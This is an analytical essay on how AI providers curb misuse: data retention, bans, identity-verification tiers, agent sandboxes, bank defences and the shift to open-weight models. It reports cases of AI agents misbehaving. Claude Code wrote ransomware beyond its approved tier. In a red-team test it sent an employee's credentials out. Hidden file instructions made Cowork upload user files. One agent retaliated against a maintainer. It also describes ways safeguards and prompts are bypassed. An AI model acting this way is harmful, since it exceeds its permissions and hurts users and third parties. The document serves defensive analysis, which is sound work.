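Detecting misuse that unfolds slowly requires keeping data. In 2025 OpenAI stored API requests and answers for up to 30 days by default to check for abuse, and Anthropic kept consumer chats that its classifiers had flagged for up to two years. A provider that deletes data after 30 days would never see all of a six-month project at once unless something early on had led it to keep the record. Longer storage would help, but nearly all the extra data would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

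Stored conversations can also leak, and governments can demand them. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts 75 requests for the content of users' activity in the second half of 2025, of which 62 led to disclosure. In the next six months, content requests rose to 146 and requests for other data rose from 224 to 620. User growth may explain part of the increase, but anyone who tells an agent about their health or their employer's secrets has some reason to care how long the company keeps the record.

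Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores neither their requests nor the agent's answers. A hospital or law firm may be unable to use an agent without such an agreement. The provider can still run classifiers while the agent works, and a recurrent monitor like Alfano and colleagues' could keep its memory throughout a single session without storing the text. But after the session ends, an investigator has nothing to read and may be unable to check a tip from another company.

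A partial solution is to keep only scores. A provider could record that an account triggered its cyber classifier seven times in a week and discard what the user wrote. This protects the content fairly well, but a reviewer could not tell an authorised test from a break-in. The provider would have to ask the customer or ignore the pattern.

Monitoring also leads to wrongful bans. In the illustration with two automated checks, more than half of the remaining alarms were false, so banning every flagged user would punish more honest users than harmful ones. Human review should reduce mistakes, but it means a stranger reads private conversations. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and requires confidentiality. A former reviewer told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that the work had felt like reading people's diaries.

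OpenAI lets users appeal and says it reviews those appeals. Users need to know roughly what they are accused of to argue their case, but a detailed explanation would also help an attacker avoid detection next time. The company could name the rule and the conversation in question without revealing how it detected the problem. It could also publish how many bans it issues and how many it reverses, which would give outsiders some idea of its error rate. A mistaken ban is especially harmful to someone who relies on an agent, because it can stop every workflow they have built and, if the provider also closes their other accounts, leave them with no quick way to restart.

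## Giving verified users fewer restrictions

Monitoring relies on what users have already done. A provider can also check users' identity and work before they start, and relax its safeguards for those it has verified. This helps most when the provider can't tell from a request whether the user is a defender or a criminal. An employer's name, a professional certificate or a record of reporting security flaws gives the provider some evidence.

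Anthropic errs on the side of blocking unverified users. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work".

### What a check does to the blocking rule

Under the blocking rule, if a bad request (*H*) does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless block (*B*), the provider should block a request when *p*, the chance that the sender means harm, is above about 0.1%. Suppose 20,000 people ask for exploit code and 100 of them are criminals. Then *p* is 0.5%, so the provider should block all 20,000.

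Now suppose all 20,000 apply for verification, and the check approves 80% of the honest applicants and 5% of the criminals. It admits 15,920 honest people and five criminals, so *p* falls to about 0.03%, which is low enough that the provider should help everyone it approved. The same check would be too weak for more dangerous work. If *H* were 10,000 times *B*, the threshold would be 0.01%, and the provider could admit at most one of the 100 criminals. That is a good reason to have several levels of access and to ask for more proof at each higher level.

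Almost 4,000 honest people fail this check and stay blocked. The result also depends on who applies, so a tedious application form can make verification less safe as well as less convenient. If the form puts off four fifths of the honest people but none of the criminals, the provider approves about 3,200 honest people and the same five criminals. This raises *p* to about 0.16%, which is too high, even though the check is just as accurate.

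### One researcher's application

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton (2026) describes going through an early version of Anthropic's check. In April 2026, Helton asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for hooks, small programs that the code-management tool Git runs automatically. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request. The error message suggested editing the request, switching to an older Claude model or applying to the Cyber Verification Program, and linked to the application form.

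Helton applied, and a few days later Anthropic approved the account for "Dual-use cybersecurity activities". Some work, including writing ransomware, remained off limits, but Claude Code wrote ransomware when Helton asked for it. Helton concluded that the remaining restriction was "more of a suggestion" and that the verification process "wasn't exactly robust".

This is one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.7, and Helton doesn't report whether the ransomware worked or whether Claude would have written it before the approval. But it illustrates how a provider that relaxes its classifiers to permit exploits may have to rely on the model's own refusals to stop ransomware.

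### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic used to grant access to its least restricted models largely by selecting users and organisations individually. In 2025 it manually vetted the users it exempted from its weapons classifiers. In April 2026 only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic supplied the model to them through Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release.

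On 6 October 2026 Anthropic introduced three tiers of access to replace the single level that Helton had received. All three include Mythos 5.2, so a bug bounty hunter with a passport and a paid plan can apply to use a model from the line that Anthropic once restricted to a few dozen organisations.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
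| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals must show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. They must also attest that they use multi-factor login and replace their API keys at least every seven days.

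Anthropic asks for much more at the Red Team tier, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A testing firm can prove its competence with one piece of evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government, and applicants must explain which work the Red Team tier doesn't allow.

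No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference or any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology safeguards also stay on. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have requests refused or blocked for work that their tier allows.

By default, approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty research. A firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs a second approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves. Without these limits, a verified company could resell its access to people who haven't been checked.

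### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By May it had three levels, and the company published answers from each. When a user asked for a working demonstration of an attack on a known flaw in popular web software, GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards declined and offered to check for vulnerable versions instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack and a practice server to try it on. This model declined to attack a live server, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised work, built the tool to do so.

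In this example, from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the user identified the live server only by its address. OpenAI had reason to trust the user, but nothing in the published exchange showed who owned the server. An identity check can't establish that, because an honest tester may have permission to attack one machine but not another. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely heavily on the customer's word that a test is authorised. OpenAI's terms require authorisation for every target, and Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

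In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for offensive testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal safeguards | 1.5% |
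| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the completion rate barely changed because the model itself still refused. OpenAI had to train a separate model to get past those refusals. Verifying users therefore does little for some kinds of work if the provider relaxes only its classifiers. However, the test consists of offensive requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with defensive work, which is its intended use.

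Red seems to add mostly permission rather than skill, since GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on some of OpenAI's skill tests and lost on others. That permission can still be valuable. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, whom OpenAI quotes as an early customer, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort.

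OpenAI has since become stricter with individuals. The August announcement offered access to "approved individuals" as well as organisations, but under its November 2026 terms an individual can apply only for Blue. Applicants must be at least 18, pay for a plan and own a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but no longer covers the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval on top of Red.

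OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions have nearly reversed since April, when Axios contrasted OpenAI's wide access with Anthropic's short list. An individual can now apply for looser safeguards on Anthropic's newest Mythos model but not on OpenAI's newest general models. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers.

In June, OpenAI told customers to reserve a separate organisation or workspace for this work. Administrators can now enable Daybreak for particular people and projects, and in the Codex app it stays off until the user turns it on. This is another sensible change, because a verified person who spends most of the day on ordinary programming can keep the normal safeguards for that work.

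### Verification in biology

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals Mythos 5.1, instead of the Opus fallback, with safeguards that permit biology research and development. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company developed the program with the US government, had enrolled the first participants by September 2026, and planned to admit more scientists.

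The announcement gives some idea of what unverified biologists miss. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 biological targets, an early step in making many drugs, and outside laboratories tested them. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic calls typical. Anthropic chose the example, and Opus might do well at the same task, but *B* is clearly sometimes larger than the loss from getting a slightly worse answer.

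*H* is also far larger in biology than in most computer security, so the blocking rule requires a stricter check. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI examines their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. An independent biologist or a student cannot join the programme, even if they prove their identity with a passport.

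### Who gets left out

Beginners are the least likely to qualify under nearly all these rules. Anthropic lets individual researchers apply for Defense Access but asks them to describe their security work, and someone who has just started has none to describe. People teaching themselves to write exploits can't apply for the Red Team tier as individuals, however much identification they provide. A freelance tester would struggle too, because the route for small firms requires two certified testers.

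OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The blocking rule partly supports this, because blocking a person who protects thousands of computers does more harm than blocking a hobbyist. This criterion also gives learners the lowest priority, since most of the good they might do is years away.

Anthropic replies in part that nobody needs verification to review code, repair known flaws or sort through security alerts. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days with better evidence. Another option is to let anyone attack a practice server that the agent has set up in a sealed environment. A student could learn a lot that way without being verified, although some of the resulting code would also work on real targets.

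Even well-qualified defenders may need a less-restricted model before they have access to one. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio recalls that responders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could not use frontier models during a security incident. Goller thinks Daybreak Blue fixes this problem. It does for organisations that enrol in advance, but even two days is a long wait for a company with an attacker already in its network.

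### Who decides, and what applicants hand over

These programmes also give a few companies power over who counts as a defender. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can apply again, but Anthropic's published rules include no appeal to anyone outside the company. The US government is another gatekeeper for the Specialized tier and the biology programme. After the export order of June 2026, a foreign electricity company that wants to test its own grid has reason to question how reliable its access would be.

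OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, but argues that it is better to give trusted people access now because attackers will get these abilities anyway and defenders have little time to prepare. This is a good argument against blocking everyone, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should decide who gets access. Independent bodies could do more of the checking. Anthropic already accepts accreditation from CREST, an industry organisation, and a credential that several providers recognised would also save people from sending their passports to each one.

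Applicants also give up some privacy. Anthropic's programme requires identity documents and, by default, data retention, so that the company can monitor for misuse. The retained data may describe flaws that the customer hasn't fixed yet, which would make it very useful to a thief. Organisations that already have an exemption from retention can keep it for internal work. OpenAI handles data retention separately, and approval for Daybreak doesn't include an exemption.

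Anthropic plans to let eligible businesses keep the data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic says the customer's own staff would then do any human review by default. That protects clients' secrets and should work against a rogue employee, but it would work badly if the organisation itself were misusing the model.

### Stolen accounts and verified people who do harm

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one because it has weaker safeguards and a respectable name, so both companies ask a lot about logins and keys. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for three weeks. A key that expired after seven days would have stopped them sooner, unless they could also steal its replacement. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived keys, even for Defense Access, and will require a login method that resists phishing.

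Sharing is harder to prevent. OpenAI forbids customers from sharing or selling Daybreak access, and Anthropic's upper tiers admit only members of the team named in the application. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Defense Access is much looser, because on a Team plan it applies to every user in the organisation. One successful application can therefore relax the safeguards for employees Anthropic has never checked.

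Some people will pass every check and then do harm. In the earlier example, five of the 15,925 approved users were criminals, and verification gave them a more useful tool. The consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform was probably who he or she appeared to be, and a passport check would not have revealed the platform. Verification is better at exposing people like the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign, who falsely claimed to be security professionals.

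Verification also makes users who commit crimes easier to trace and bans harder to evade, since returning means passing another identity check. Helton compares this to the rules for banks, which must identify their customers, learn what their normal activity looks like and monitor risky customers more closely. American law made banks liable for what malicious customers did with their money. Helton can't tell whether Anthropic built its programme for safety or as protection against similar lawsuits, and doubts that the programme would help in court if it doesn't work.

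Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works, because the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish don't include approval rates or the number of verified users later caught misusing their access. The only sign of demand in those rules is Anthropic's remark that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because so many people want them. To replace the invented 80% and 5% in the example with real figures, a company would have to publish how many honest applicants it turns away and have outsiders try to get verified with false documents.

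## Limits on an agent's tools, and agents the provider cannot supervise

Limits on an agent's tools don't depend on the user's honesty. A criminal can get past an identity check with a forged document and past a refusal with a false story, but an agent with no network connection can't scan a stranger's server, whatever reason the user gives. However, somebody can usually switch these limits off, often the user.

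Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, explains why the company puts so much work into limiting what agents can reach. Better training makes a harmful action less likely, but the damage one action can do grows as agents get more access, so Anthropic uses these limits to try to cap that damage. The Frontier Model Forum calls such controls deterministic because they apply a fixed rule every time, whereas refusals and classifiers only reduce the chance of harm.

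### Who can switch off each limit

A confirmation prompt asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic concluded that they paid less attention the more prompts they saw. The 93% doesn't prove this, since most actions a coding agent proposes are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. But the Frontier Model Forum also worries that people who click through prompts create only an "illusion of oversight".

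As with the forged expense claims, a prompt doesn't restrain a user who wants the harm. Neither does Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves the safer commands on the user's behalf. The classifier catches about 83% of "overeager" actions and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, but an intrusion the user asked for doesn't count as overeager.

Permissions determine which files, accounts and functions the agent can use. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for people who don't program, can be allowed to read a folder, change its contents, or change them without deleting anything. Some other agents can browse while logged out, without holding the user's passwords. The user normally grants these permissions and can grant more, but in a company an administrator can set them instead, which also restrains a dishonest employee.

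A sandbox confines the agent's programs to a sealed-off environment, and network limits control which outside addresses those programs can contact. Who can remove these restrictions depends largely on whose computer the programs run on. In the claude.ai chat app, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, where the user has no control over the boundary. Claude Code's sandbox is on the user's machine, and a process outside it decides whether to enforce it for each command, so a tired or malicious user can approve an exception.

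The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and nothing outside could grant exceptions. But if the virtual machine failed to start properly, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the part that talks to the user and plans the work out of the virtual machine, but the code that Cowork executes still ran inside it.

Rate and spending caps limit how much an agent does. A provider counts requests on its own servers, so a user can't remove the cap, though they may be able to open more accounts. Deciding what to count is difficult. In the dating-app fraud, each Claude-driven persona sent an average of about 36 messages a day. If the personas were all about equally active, a daily cap of 50 messages each would have had little effect on most of them. The studio as a whole sent about 170,000 messages a day, but a popular,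 honest companion app might send as many.

Spending caps are more useful against stolen API keys, because a thief who has only the key can't raise the owner's cap. With a cap of a few dollars a day on each key, the activist who attacked European political parties would have had to steal more keys or do less.

### What a sandbox keeps in

Sandboxes are best for experiments whose results can stay inside them. For example, a student can set up a deliberately vulnerable server in a sandbox with no network connection, have an agent attack it and then delete everything. The attack can't reach anyone else, so the provider has less reason to interrupt it.

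Honest users also get fewer interruptions. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox in which the agent can change files only in its working folder and has no network access unless the user allows it. Permission prompts fell by 84%. But an agent without network access can't book a train, so most of the everyday tasks that people try require loosening the sandbox's restrictions.

Many sandboxes protect the user better than they protect anyone else. This was the case with the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer. To protect other people, a sandbox has to limit what the agent can send out.

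Limits on outgoing traffic can work even when the model detects nothing wrong. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction had come from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. A user deliberately stealing an employer's credentials would have looked much the same. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defences were to block the outgoing connection and to keep the credentials where the agent couldn't read them. These defences work against a deliberate thief only if somebody else controls the settings.

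An approved connection can also allow more than its designer intended. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own API, so its network filter allowed that traffic. An outsider reported that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files through that API to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed this because it checked only the destination. Anthropic now lets these requests through only if they carry a token from the user's own session. Anthropic describes approving an address as granting every function available there. This also helps in thinking about misuse, because an agent that can send email to confirm a hotel booking can also send a scam.

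A sandbox doesn't stop users from copying out what an agent makes inside it. The banned users who built malware with Claude could have built it in a sealed container and then taken the finished program. Preventing that requires the model to refuse, a classifier to catch the misuse, or the provider to ban the user.

Isolation can make misuse harder to notice. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs from the machine afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring, so an employer might learn of an employee's misuse only after it had ended.

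### Agents that people run themselves

Users control nearly all the limits on agents that run on OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh. OpenClaw's *Security* documentation assumes a single trusted operator. By default, the agent can run commands on the operator's machine without asking. OpenClaw's sandbox is "off by default", and a separate setting, which *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* calls an "escape hatch", lets commands run outside it.

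These are reasonable choices for a personal assistant, and OpenClaw documents them openly. Its controls mostly protect the operator from other people. For example, the agent ignores direct messages from strangers until the operator approves them. OpenClaw describes approval prompts as "guardrails for operator intent", but they are optional, so an operator who intends harm can leave them off.

The table compares an agent that runs on its provider's servers with two ways of running one at home.

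| Limit | Provider's servers | User's machine, provider's model | User's machine, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and network limits | Provider controls them | User controls them | User controls them |
| Confirmation prompts | Provider sets them, but the user can approve everything | User can turn them off | User can turn them off |
| Rate caps on the model | Provider controls them | Provider controls them | None beyond the speed of the hardware |
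| Refusals | Part of the model | Part of the model | Part of the model, but the user can choose or train a version without them |
| Classifiers and account monitoring | Cover the whole task | Cover only what reaches that provider's model | None, unless the user adds them |
| Limits set by banks and websites | Remain | Remain | Remain |

When someone runs OpenClaw on Claude or GPT, every request the agent sends the model still passes through the provider's servers. Classifiers can score the requests there, and the provider can close the account. This protection is weaker when the user switches between several companies' models, as the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh did.

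With an open-weight model, nobody supervises the requests. A guide from Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, explains how to set up OpenClaw with a small open-weight model called Qwen 2.5, then save and share the finished set-up so that other people can start the same agent with a single command. The guide is meant to make OpenClaw safer by putting it in a sandbox, but it also shows how little skill it takes to run an agent without a model provider.

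Small models have drawbacks for criminals as well. OpenClaw warns operators not to use them for agents that have tools or read untrusted material, because outsiders can hijack these agents more easily. It recommends the best current models instead. A criminal who takes this advice will need either a hosted model, which comes with its provider's safeguards, or a large open-weight model, which takes much more hardware to run.

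### Defences at banks and websites

An agent usually has to use someone else's service to do harm. It can't empty a bank account without dealing with the bank, and the bank can impose its own limits no matter which model the agent runs on.

In October 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that large US banks were finding unapproved agents inside customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Sources at the banks also described agents that seemed to act without instructions from the customer. This claim is hard to assess because, according to the same report, many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

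The number of agents is also unclear. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily count of the agents the brokerage has blocked and said "it's not many", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reported earlier that banks designed their fraud and identity checks for human customers, and that those checks may not work well when software acts as the customer.

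Banks differ in how much they let outside agents do. Morgan Stanley blocks them altogether. Citi bars them from logging in or making payments but lets customers share read-only account data with some approved services (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America wants a human to approve before any money leaves an account.

Bank of America's approach is especially promising because a confirmation prompt can stop misuse if it goes to the potential victim instead of the person directing the agent. Suppose a thief has an agent log in with a stolen password and try to send $5,000 to a new recipient. If the bank asks the account holder to approve the payment on their own phone, the theft fails, whether the agent runs on GPT or on an open-weight model on the thief's own computer. This doesn't help when the account holder is the criminal, or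 when a romance scammer has already persuaded the victim to approve the payment.

A complete ban also costs honest customers money. An agent could move idle cash from a checking account, which pays 0.1% on average, to an account paying between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, the customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. The banks may be genuinely concerned about security and liability, but they also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Read-only access lets an agent point out the better rate without being able to move the money.

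Any rule aimed at agents also depends on recognising them. Amazon told the AI company Perplexity that its AI products weren't welcome in Amazon's store before Perplexity released a browser with a built-in shopping agent. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued under anti-hacking laws and won a temporary ban in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted it on 4 August.

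*Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that Perplexity's agent sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions, and that only the user's computer communicated with Amazon. The court therefore found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's systems. In September the same court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon can still bring other claims, such as breach of its terms of service, and the court might decide differently about an agent that contacts the website directly from its maker's servers.

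Because of this last point, a provider that runs its agent in its own cloud may have less protection from such lawsuits than one whose agent works through the user's computer, even though the cloud agent is easier to supervise.

Labels would let websites treat honest agents differently, for example by giving them read-only access, but they won't stop a criminal, who has no reason to use one. To prevent misuse, a service would do better to limit harmful actions, such as a payment to a new recipient or a thousand reports against one post, whether a person or an agent takes them. Bank of America, Capital One and others published principles for agents that shop and pay, though Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that payment companies were already moving ahead with the technology. Volunteers have far fewer resources than large banks. Shambaugh's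 project could enforce its own rule on agents but had no control over the website where the agent retaliated.

### Does blocking only move misuse to open-weight models?

A common objection to strict safeguards is that the people they block will download an open-weight model instead. If so, the safeguards inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone. How far this is true depends on three quantities. Let *b* be the share of harmful attempts that a provider blocks, *s* the share of blocked users who switch, and *u* the usefulness of the substitute compared with the original. If every attempt would do the same amount of harm, total harm falls by

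*b*(1 − *su*)

Suppose the provider blocks 90% of attempts, 60% of the blocked users switch to another model, and the substitute is half as useful. Of every 100 units of harm, 10 remain from attempts the provider missed. The users who switch would have caused 54 units with the original model and cause 27 with the substitute. The total is 37, so harm falls by 63%. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with the provider still blocking 90% of attempts.

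| Blocked users who switch | Usefulness of the substitute | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% | 45% |
| 60% | 100% | 36% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The objection is completely right only in the last row, where everyone switches and loses nothing by it.

All of these inputs are invented. Companies test their classifiers on sample attacks, but nobody has measured what share of real attempts they block, because a provider can't count the ones it misses. A provider also has trouble measuring switching, because it can't see what people do after they leave. Usefulness is easier to test, but it varies a lot between tasks.

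In Anthropic's tests, drone-steering code written by the open-weight model Kimi K3 hit the target 8% as often as Claude Opus 5's, but Kimi K3 was roughly 76% as accurate as the best Claude model at working out where people lived. With these figures for *u*, and the other two values kept at 90% and 60%, blocking reduces harm by 86% for the drone task and 49% for finding people. Test scores are a crude measure of usefulness, though, because someone who only wants to know which city a person lives in may not care whether the error is 20 km or 26 km.

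Refusals won't stop many of the users who switch. Some open-weight models, such as Llama 3, are more cautious, but a user who can choose any model will choose one that helps, like the small models that never refused a task in the Fudan phone study.

There is less evidence on adoption. The AI Agent Index covers popular products, which may not be the ones criminals choose. Mali's intelligence service runs its surveillance platform on a local model, so at least one serious user has managed without a provider. But several groups of attackers stole API keys for Claude when they could have downloaded a model for free. This suggests they thought the hosted models were considerably better, although a stolen key also saved them the cost of hardware.

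The calculation may be too optimistic because the most dangerous users are probably also the most willing to switch. Suppose a tenth of the users cause 90% of the harm and all of them switch, while enough of the others give up to keep the overall rate at 60%. Harm then falls by 47% instead of 63%. Casual users are more likely to give up. For example, some of the people who used Grok to undress strangers in photos presumably wouldn't have installed an image generator to do it.

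Blocking can also deprive the provider of information. If the provider lets a suspicious user continue with low-risk work, it may learn enough to warn a victim or identify other accounts. If the user moves to a private computer, the provider has no record of what they do there. This is a good reason to monitor some doubtful requests instead of blocking them, though it doesn't justify helping someone build a weapon.

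Honest users can switch to another model too, which weakens the objection. Whether to block a request depends on how the harm prevented compares with the loss to honest users, and an alternative model reduces both. If honest and harmful users were equally likely to switch and found the substitute equally useful, the two reductions would cancel out, and the provider should block the same requests as before. The objection therefore depends on criminals switching more readily than honest users. They may well do so, since employers can forbid staff from using unapproved models. But even if every criminal switched to a model half as useful and no honest user switched, the threshold for blocking would only double, for example from a 0.1% chance of harm to 0.2%.

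Open-weight models will also improve, so a block that prevents a lot of harm this year may prevent much less in two years. Providers answer that the delay gives defenders time to prepare, which helps if defenders use it. For example, a bank that starts asking account holders to approve unusual payments will be better protected against stolen passwords even after the best open-weight model matches today's Claude.
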